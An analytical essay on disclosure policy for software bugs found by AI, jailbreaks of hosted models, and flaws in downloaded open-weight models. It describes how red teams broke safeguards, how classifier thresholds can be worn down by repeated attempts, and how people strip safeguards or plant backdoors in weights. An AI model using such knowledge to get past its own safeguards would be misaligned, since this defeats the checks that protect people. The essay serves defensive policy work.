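The team planned to release patches on 22 October. On 20 October, someone posted the bugs' CVE numbers online, and the team moved the release to 21 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team could not release at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, released repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other users waited for theirs (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

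Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by saying that his company had found the bug in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt, and that other vendors had confirmed attacks (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). A researcher had told Chainguard that day that something was coming in PHP, which must have narrowed the search. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended whenever someone probed would be worthless.

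Amazon, however, recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so that leak cannot have caused them. The attackers may have found the bug themselves or stolen the details. Both new policies treat bugs under attack differently from other bugs, but in the PHP case, people who had worked on the same embargo could not agree whether an attack had taken place.

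Whittaker (2026) argues in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the embargo largely held. Large hosting companies got the fix before the public, and the mass break-ins he had expected did not follow. He also credits luck, since the bugs were hard to exploit.

A 60-day deadline would have made the August report public on 10 October, and a 30-day deadline on 10 September. The fix was probably not ready on either date, since vendors were still testing it on 17 October. Anthropic could have used its exception for difficult fixes, while Project Zero's rule has no general exception of that kind. An earlier deadline might have led the team to choose a fix sooner, but an attack on most of the web could also have become public before a patch was available.

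### Severity and the wait after a patch

Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for timing because it affects how much damage a bug can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is a good argument against assuming that a minor bug will stay secret. But possible damage matters a great deal when a vendor with limited staff has to decide which bug to fix first. Anthropic's extra 15 days for lesser bugs lets a vendor fix the serious ones first. The difference may be small in practice, because Project Zero only reports bugs of substantial severity.

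Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's own severity rating, which is a weakness because a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a bug medium instead of high.

Anthropic waits after a patch before publishing full details, to give users time to install the fix before attackers can read detailed instructions. Project Zero thinks attackers can get the same information from the patch. Skilled attackers often can, but the mass attack on cPanel servers followed the release of exploit code, which suggests that many attackers still rely on other people's work. Anthropic's wait probably offers some protection against that larger group. However, defenders cannot use the full details to check for break-ins during the wait, and Anthropic may shorten it when earlier publication would help them.

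### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried most that a sudden cut would give attackers details of unfixed bugs while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts this, so the deadline falls in stages over more than a year. Vendors also warned that strict deadlines could lead them to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others, and that a vendor unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero hopes that a demanding but realistic schedule will lead vendors to fix all bugs faster. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that vendors will give up, but it is less convincing on priorities, because a vendor that cannot fix everything in time will still have a reason to start with the bugs that have a publication date.

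Large vendors can at least hire people, but many open-source maintainers work in their spare time, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports they receive. The PHP security team published 15 CVEs between July and mid-October 2026 and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a sample reply that asks the finder for up to two weeks to make a first assessment. Taking the full two weeks would use nearly half of Anthropic's 30 days before anyone began a repair.

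Anthropic says it will include guidance with each report, provide a patch or workaround where it can, and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. The agreed pace should spare maintainers a sudden flood of reports, but it doesn't shorten the total time that bugs stay unfixed. A bug that Anthropic has yet to report has no deadline, and someone else can find it just as easily in the meantime.

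### The case for no embargo at all

Some maintainers go further and question whether bugs found by language models should be kept secret at all. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find a bug that a language model had found. If so, there would be little point in keeping it secret.

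Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. In a follow-up the next day, he wrote that the flood of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with fixes, and he worried that the AI companies might train later models on those reports. If he made reports public as soon as they arrived, the whole community could help, instead of only a few exhausted specialists.

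Bachmeyer (2026) made the case more forcefully in the same thread. He quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's Linux distribution and had seen several groups report the same AI-found bug during its embargo. If honest researchers are finding the same bug, Bachmeyer argued, an attacker may have found it too. He thought it more prudent to refuse the embargo and fix the bug in public, since secrecy also slows the repair.

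Stanley's colleagues gave him three reasons to keep embargoes. Some business contracts with AI companies forbid training on customers' prompts. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. And AI searches are slow and expensive, so a bug that one person found with a model may not be easy for another to find. The first two reasons address only leaks through training data, not the possibility that another person runs the same search. The third is stronger, but it weakens as models become cheaper and more capable.

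A participant posting as ROI AI objected that public reports would put maintainers under more pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that this participant was a chatbot, but the objection is serious. Every attacker can learn from a public report where to look, including those who would never have run the search. Refusing an embargo therefore makes most sense when the bug is easy to find and quick to fix. PHP2Shell was a poor candidate for this, because publishing it in August would have exposed most websites for weeks. Stanley settled on a compromise, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they need them.

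### OpenAI sets no date

OpenAI also reports bugs in other people's software, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025 version) sets no deadline: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the bug, the vendor is unreachable, or the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence", among other reasons.

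This suits a project like PHP, where the repair was hard and the team was working on it full time. But a vendor that wants to delay knows only that OpenAI might eventually lose patience. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI has waited too long, as they could if the policy set a 30-day deadline.

### What these policies leave out

All three policies apply to software bugs that the issuing company finds and reports to someone else. If Claude finds a bug in serving software such as vLLM, Anthropic's 30- or 45-day deadline applies. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Project Zero's sets a deadline for jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy also generally excludes reports that outside researchers make to Anthropic, which a separate policy covers. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude therefore cannot use the new deadlines to decide when to publish.

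## Jailbreaks of hosted models: how fast they are found and fixed

A disclosure deadline for a software bug is based on estimates of how long the vendor needs to write a patch and how soon someone else will find the same bug. For jailbreaks of hosted models, testers have published some figures on how long they take to find, but developers have published very few on how long they take to fix. Expert testers often jailbreak a leading model within hours, sometimes with help from its developer. The few fixes with known dates took between one business day and about three weeks, and testers have found more jailbreaks after a fix.

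### How long testers take

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose red team attacks models so that developers can strengthen them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reports that his team had broken every model it tried. He compares two that were released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the difference to deliberate investment in safeguards, because more capable models were otherwise only slightly harder to break.

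Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". A single jailbreak time can be misleading because developers protect some subjects much better than others. AISI took about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but about 10 minutes to get other harmful answers from it. Times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

In April 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out as an agent. AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's safety report for the model, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared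 to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

AISI also got past safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, cites this account.

Anthropic had reported a much better result in January 2026. CNAS writes that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in 198,000 attempts, produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences, although testers found narrower ones. That averages one attempt every 31 seconds, so an "attempt" was probably a single message or an automated try. This is hard to compare with six hours of focused work by AISI's specialists. The attackers' tools also improved in February, when AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique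 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Other testers have used less specialised methods. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, spent 40 hours on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. A later FAR.AI study combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), whose co-author Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. This finding may matter more for disclosure than AISI's times, because if simple techniques produce so many jailbreaks, other people have probably found some of them already, and fixing one leaves many more.

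OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best jailbreak and all safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with the same jailbreak.

| Target | Tester | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models, released six months apart | AISI | Not given | About 10 minutes; more than seven hours | Jailbreaks of both |
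| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | FAR.AI | Not given | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's defences, January 2026 | Red-teamers | Not given | More than 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak, some narrower ones |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Not given | Six hours | Universal cybersecurity jailbreak |
| Fable 5, before release | AISI | Not given | Hours for single exchanges, days for agent work | A jailbreak of disputed breadth |
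| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | AISI | Details of the safeguards and live classifier labels | Often hours | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | OpenAI's automated search | The developer's own | More than 700,000 chip-hours | Best attack solved 10.0% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four leading models | FAR.AI | Simple public techniques | Not given | Tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two models |

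### Whether AISI's Fable 5 jailbreak was universal

AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's public statements. On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, and it named AISI among the testers. It repeated on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that nobody had found one.

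The difference probably comes from how each defines "universal". Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Davies uses the word for jailbreaks that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A technique that keeps working through a long task, but only for a few kinds of task, would meet his definition but not Anthropic's. A fix before launch can't explain the difference, because Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that rules out even one it had since fixed.

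CNAS also separates these two properties, into "depth" and "universality". It calls AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but does not use that word for the one on Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique on Fable 5 was deep but narrow. It is unclear how narrow it was, and Anthropic benefits from the stricter definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 claims more modestly that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

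Anthropic's wording had changed by September. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a different and possibly weaker claim. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique a score of zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, so a universal jailbreak known only to AISI might not count as "critical".

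### Testing with the developer's help

AISI's times come from tests it runs under voluntary agreements with AI developers, which is an unusual arrangement. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under such agreements. In each round, the testers break a safeguard, the developer strengthens it, and the testers try again.

Starting in May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, first for ChatGPT Agent and then for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received, including unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports.

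Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI similar help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access to early classifiers, the classifiers' scores for each request, and models without safeguards. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. In May 2026, Microsoft also agreed to work with AISI on testing safeguards.

A criminal has none of this help and would probably need longer. OpenAI writes that, by the end of the 2025 work, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 is therefore a poor estimate of when the first criminal would find the same jailbreak. On the other hand, AISI has only one red team, while a popular model has many users, some of whom try to break it.

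Joint testing also avoids most of the problems of coordinated disclosure. The tester already knows whom to tell, and the developer already trusts the report. But the public learns less, because the developer often decides what to publish. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives no findings of its own from the 2025 work and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, the US standards agency, did much the same for CAISI's part.

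### What a fix involves

A developer that receives a jailbreak report first has to reproduce it, running the prompts several times because a model's answers vary. Some claims fail at this step or end in dispute. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. The developer may also search past conversations for signs that someone has already used the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, so it may be unable to check the earliest misuse if a finder waits two months to report.

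Next the developer tests how widely the technique works. OpenAI first checks whether a reported jailbreak produces forbidden answers to several different requests, then tries it on long hacking exercises. It also measures whether the jailbreak makes the model less capable. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so only the safeguards could stop an attacker. The developer also needs to try variants of the jailbreak at this stage.

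The fix for a jailbreak depends on which safeguards it got past. GPT-5.6 has several layers of them. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower AI monitor checks those and blocks dangerous answers. On the two larger versions, Sol and Terra, another classifier tracks the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the monitor checks it. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

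Blocking accounts is probably the quickest remedy. OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban the account of a user who repeatedly asks for dangerous help, but it calls this "a coarse tool" because legitimate security work can look the same. A ban also doesn't stop other people who know the technique. Some jailbreaks exploit a mistake in how the developer connected the product's parts. In 2025 AISI found settings that let harmful material enter or leave ChatGPT Agent without being checked, and OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration.

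If the classifier checked the attack but labeled it harmless, the developer can make the classifier stricter or retrain it on examples of the attack. Retraining the model itself takes more work, and the result can be worse in some respects. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5, with the pass rate rising from 91.7% to 98.9%, but the rate of safe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher severity rating when a technique exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

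Before release, the developer has to check that the new safeguard doesn't block too many ordinary requests. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a technique reported by Amazon's researchers more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic accepted the extra blocking and said it would refine the classifier later.

Even a fix on the developer's own servers may not reach everyone at once. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, it started with its own services and promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Fable 5 had been withdrawn, and a fix to a live model might reach the cloud companies faster. But a finder who confirms a fix in the developer's own app can't assume that it works everywhere.

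Older versions also complicate fixes, because business customers often stay on one version of a model so that their products keep behaving the same way. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, users of its coding tool Codex and of ChatGPT Work remained on the July versions. A developer can add an outside classifier to an old version without changing the model's answers to ordinary questions, but retraining would turn it into a different model. Some classifiers do not carry over between models either. OpenAI separately trains the ones that monitor internal activity for each model, because the patterns of activity differ.

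### The safety margin

A classifier's strength depends largely on where the developer sets its threshold. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at or above a threshold. In one day, it receives 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests. These invented figures illustrate the tradeoff between blocking attacks and letting harmless requests through.

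| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each attack blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 100 (0.1%) | About 1 |
| 70 | 90 | 1,000 (1%) | About 11 |
| 50 | 99 | 5,000 (5%) | About 51 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 blocks 20 more attacks and 900 more harmless requests, or 45 harmless requests for each extra attack. Lowering it from 70 to 50 blocks only nine more attacks and another 4,000 harmless requests, or about 444 for each extra attack. The ratio rises because the last few attacks look most like ordinary work.

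The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a request for a complete set of attack tools scores 95, a request to look for flaws in some code scores 60, and a jailbreak lowers each score by 30 points. With the threshold at 90, the request for attack tools now scores 65 and gets through, but a threshold of 50 still blocks it. The milder request, now at 30, gets through even at 50, but a defender might have asked for the same thing. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 50 points would get the request for attack tools past either threshold.

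Anthropic puts the technique in Amazon's report in the milder group. It believes the researchers got routine defensive help from within the margin, but not the dangerous abilities the margin is meant to block. Anthropic's tests support this, since weaker models could find the same software flaws, although the company was judging its own product.

An attacker can also keep trying. At a threshold of 50, one attack in 100 gets through, so someone who sends 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, if each attempt has the same independent chance. But they should expect about 99 blocks for every success, which gives a developer that watches for repeated blocks plenty of time to ban the account. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor users as well as using classifiers.

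If each step of a task needs its own jailbreak, long tasks favour the defender even more. If every step had a 90% chance of getting through, an attacker would complete 50 steps without a block only about once in 200 tries. OpenAI similarly argues that jailbreaks that work on a single task are less worrying, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the same technique works at every step.

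False alarms disrupt users less if the developer offers an alternative to refusal. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Better classifiers can also widen the safety margin while reducing false alarms. Fable 5.1 has a wider margin than Fable 5, according to Anthropic, yet its safeguards block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic also decided to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code.

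### How long fixes have taken

The fastest published fix was for ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for its user. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in it and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI writes that CAISI reported the attack immediately and that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

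Jailbreaks are likely to take longer to fix than that case suggests. Part of the attack relied on traditional software flaws, which usually have a definite fix, and blocking one step was probably enough to stop the attack. OpenAI did not have to train the model to resist every kind of hijacking. CAISI had also worked with OpenAI for more than a year, so the report reached people who were ready to act on it.

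Anthropic took longer to address the technique in Amazon's report. It announced the new classifier on 30 June, 18 days after the government order that led it to withdraw Fable 5. It had released the model three days before the order, so a report on the public version could have been at most 21 days old when the classifier was announced. Some of that time went to reviewing the evidence with the government and to tests by CAISI, so engineers may have finished the classifier earlier. They also had the advantage of working while nobody could use the model. The developer of a live model would have to choose between leaving the jailbreak open and rushing out a rough fix that blocks more harmless work.

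For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives only an upper limit on how long it took to fix jailbreaks. Four private organisations began testing on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. A jailbreak reported in the first week might have waited a month for its fix, but the maximum wait fell to days by the last week. The fix for GPT-5.5 is even harder to date. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final fix.

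Some reports may get no response. Rich Barton-Cooper says he sent a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that he had received only an automated reply. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed the problem.

These few cases come mostly from companies that chose to describe them, so they probably make repairs look quicker than they usually are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. They want an independent body to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious these are and how long they take to fix. The body would have to define "fixed" carefully. One developer might count a jailbreak as fixed when it blocks the finder's prompt in its own app, and another only when it has protected every cloud service and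 older version. Their repair times would not be comparable, which is also a problem with time to exploit.

### Blocking a whole class

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can already use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

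In 2025, AISI and CAISI developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations to evade Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching only that technique. It also used the testers' other disguised requests to improve its detection of that kind of attack. OpenAI similarly used the universal jailbreaks that AISI found that year as a test set for improving its monitors.

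The January 2026 result suggested that this work was effective. But AISI's automated technique followed a month later, and by the summer AISI was finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round. The newer safeguards were not necessarily worse, since attackers had also improved and the companies' defences differ. Davies had described the same pattern over his team's first two years, when a more sophisticated attack followed each advance in defence.

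Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right that a developer can block a known technique and close variants of it without years of research. Google's caution is more reasonable if the goal is to stop people from finding new techniques.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 comes closest to showing how often fixed jailbreaks return. After each round of repairs, AISI found at least one more universal jailbreak, and it expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the later jailbreaks were variants of those it had already fixed. If most were, publishing the details of a jailbreak even after it was fixed would give attackers a useful starting point for the next one, and would do much more harm than if most were unrelated.

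## Flaws in model weights that have already been downloaded

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later the company published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two cases because OpenAI had no way to reverse the second release.

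A developer that learns of a flaw in published weights can train and release a corrected version, but copies already downloaded keep working. They run without contacting the developer and do not update automatically as a phone or browser does, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Several people may have to act in turn before a correction reaches the person using the model.

### How a correction spreads

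Suppose a model repeats personal details from its training data, and the developer retrains it to stop this. The developer uploads the new weights to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face, and new users get them by default. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so the old weights may stay available there unless the developer deletes them.

Corrected weights spread most easily through inference providers, companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. A provider that replaces the flawed weights protects all its customers at once, much as the developer of a hosted model would. But it first has to hear about the correction and check that the new weights don't break customers' products.

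Derivative models are harder to correct. Anyone who fine-tuned the old weights, perhaps to answer legal questions, usually has to repeat that training on the new weights and test the result. Some will have lost interest by the time the new weights are released. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers derivatives whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, and 61% of those makers had published only one such model. Makers of ordinary derivatives may be more diligent, but many of them are probably hobbyists too.

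Third parties compress models so that they run on ordinary computers. Each compressed copy is a separate file, so someone has to remake it from the corrected weights. 10a Labs found that some of these repackagers act when users ask, not when developers release a new version. If nobody asks for the corrected version, it may never appear in the format that most people can run.

Finally, the user has to download the model again to get the fix. In the 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj (2025) studied in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size was 15.8 gigabytes. A user who hasn't noticed a problem has little reason to download that much data again.

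These losses multiply. Suppose a derivative's maker, a repackager, an application's developer and a user must each act before the user gets a correction. If each does so 80% of the time, 41% of users get it, and if each does so 50% of the time, 6% do. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can respond promptly and still leave most users of derivatives exposed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

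Download counts can't show how many users have switched to corrected weights or how many still use the old ones. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository, not users. A company that starts a fresh cloud server every day may add to the count each time, while someone who runs a saved copy for a year is counted once. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs counted copies, but neither measured how many users switched to a corrected version.

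The second-busiest repackager in 10a Labs' survey had published 936 compressed copies of models on Hugging Face before the whole account vanished from the site. 10a Labs writes that the models survive as copies elsewhere, but it gives no count made after the removal. For ordinary software, organisations take about three months to install a patch for a flaw that attackers are known to use. Corrected weights probably spread more slowly, because they have to pass through more people and there are no automatic updates.

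### How often people remove safeguards

When the flaw is a weak safeguard, many users don't want it corrected. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards people had removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024 (WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models using software trained on a small set of examples.

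| Source | Date of data | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 (publication) | Models that their software identified as uncensored | More than 11,000 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Hugging Face repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original stripped models on Hugging Face | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
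| WYSU | May 2026 | Models stripped by one method | More than 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its author's count | More than 3,500 |

Each source counted something different, so the rows don't form a trend. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that nobody had stripped. 10a Labs sorted the repositories with GPT-5 and did not have people check the results. WYSU's two figures are the best evidence of growth because they are based on the same label at different dates, although they probably include some compressed copies.

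Stripped models still account for a small share of downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the repositories he studied, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

To test whether the modified models had weaker safeguards, Sokhansanj gave 20 of them and five unmodified models 50 unsafe prompts, such as requests for election disinformation or help with crime. Almost none of the prompts used a jailbreak. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. (The September 2025 preprint gave 18.8% and 74.1%.) GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

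The difference is large enough to hold despite some weaknesses in the design. Most of the comparison is between different models, not between the same model before and after modification. One unmodified model, a small one from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, so the other four must have averaged only about 14%. Sokhansanj also counted partial compliance and measured whether the models complied, not whether their help was any good.

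*Guardrails Under Test* reports a similar result from a separate trial by Tech Against Terrorism, which asked 27 models for help with terrorist activities. The two models that had lost their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Other models also gave dangerous help, and across all 27, about a third of the answers gave more help with a weapon or an attack than a web search would.

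Removal can follow release quickly. The tool's author says he stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication, though his account doesn't establish how well the stripped model worked. Larger models seem to take longer, but *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped some of them within days. At that speed, the first stripped copy would exist before the end of even Anthropic's seven-day deadline for software bugs under attack. Removal can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, although only about 3% of the answers from Sokhansanj's modified models were errors or nonsense.

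### What disclosure can still achieve

A researcher who shows that a new open-weight model's safeguards can be removed tells attackers very little, since they can already download thousands of models without safeguards. An embargo also wouldn't allow the developer to fix the copies already in use. Publication can still help a company that was relying on the model's refusals to protect its customers, and it gives governments evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards.

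Publishing a convenient removal tool, however, can increase the number of stripped models. 10a Labs counted about 89 new ones a month in the 22 months before one automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026, so other methods must have become more common too, but it evidently brought in people who could not or would not have done the work by hand. A finder can avoid contributing to this increase by publishing the test results without the means to reproduce them.

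The increase in stripped models did not immediately lead to more applications. 10a Labs also counted software projects built on such models, and their number began rising in mid-2025, before the tool existed. That rise followed the growth of Ollama, a program that makes downloaded models easy to run.

Users who are warned about a planted backdoor can stop using the model without waiting for a replacement. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger, so keeping the backdoor secret mainly protects the attacker. A finder can name the affected file immediately but withhold the trigger, because publishing it would let other people attack anyone still using the model.

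Someone who finds a poisoned model may not know whether the developer is to blame. Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected training data that someone else poisoned, and that outsiders can redistribute a poisoned version of a clean model. A private report to the developer alone could therefore warn the culprit, which is a reason to tell the hosting site at the same time. If only a redistributed copy is poisoned, users can check for this by comparing their file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. This doesn't work for compressed copies, because compression changes the hash even when the model is clean.

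A weakness that nobody planted, such as the leak of personal details described above, is harder to handle. A warning helps companies that run the model on their own servers, because they can filter its answers or switch to another model. But the people whose details are in the weights cannot do anything about the copies that others hold. If the model were hosted, the finder could wait until the developer had blocked the leak before publishing the prompts that cause it. Old copies of downloaded weights may never go away, so a prompt that is too dangerous to publish today may be just as dangerous in 90 days, and the finder has to decide whether to publish it at all.

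A weakness in downloaded weights may also affect hosted models. Mistral and DeepSeek, for example, publish weights and run public chat services. An attacker can study downloaded weights without an account that the developer could ban, then try the resulting prompts on hosted services. Some prompts will fail because hosted models have extra classifiers and may use different weights. But the Inception jailbreak worked on eight companies' services, so a finder should check whether a problem affects other models before assuming it is confined to one. If hosted models are affected, an embargo gives their developers time to respond. People who run the weights themselves gain nothing from the delay unless the finder also gives them a general warning.

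Bugs in serving software need no special rule because the maintainers can patch it like any other program. Many people use the same few serving programs, so one patch can reach users of many different models. Ollama, one of these programs, appears in the instructions of 43% of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' survey.

### The case for publishing weights

A developer could avoid all these problems by never publishing its weights, but others would then lose the benefits of an open-weight model. Hospitals and other organisations can run one without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Speakers of less common languages can adapt it when the developer has no commercial reason to do so. Researchers can examine its internal workings, which they cannot do through a chat window, and check the developer's safety claims. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed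 independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

In open-source software, outside scrutiny improves security because people who find a bug can usually read the code and help repair it. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI models. Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, there is no easy and robust repair, and access to the weights makes some attacks easier. Scrutiny is still valuable, but much of the benefit comes when the developer trains its next model, and users of the current one may get a warning without a fix.

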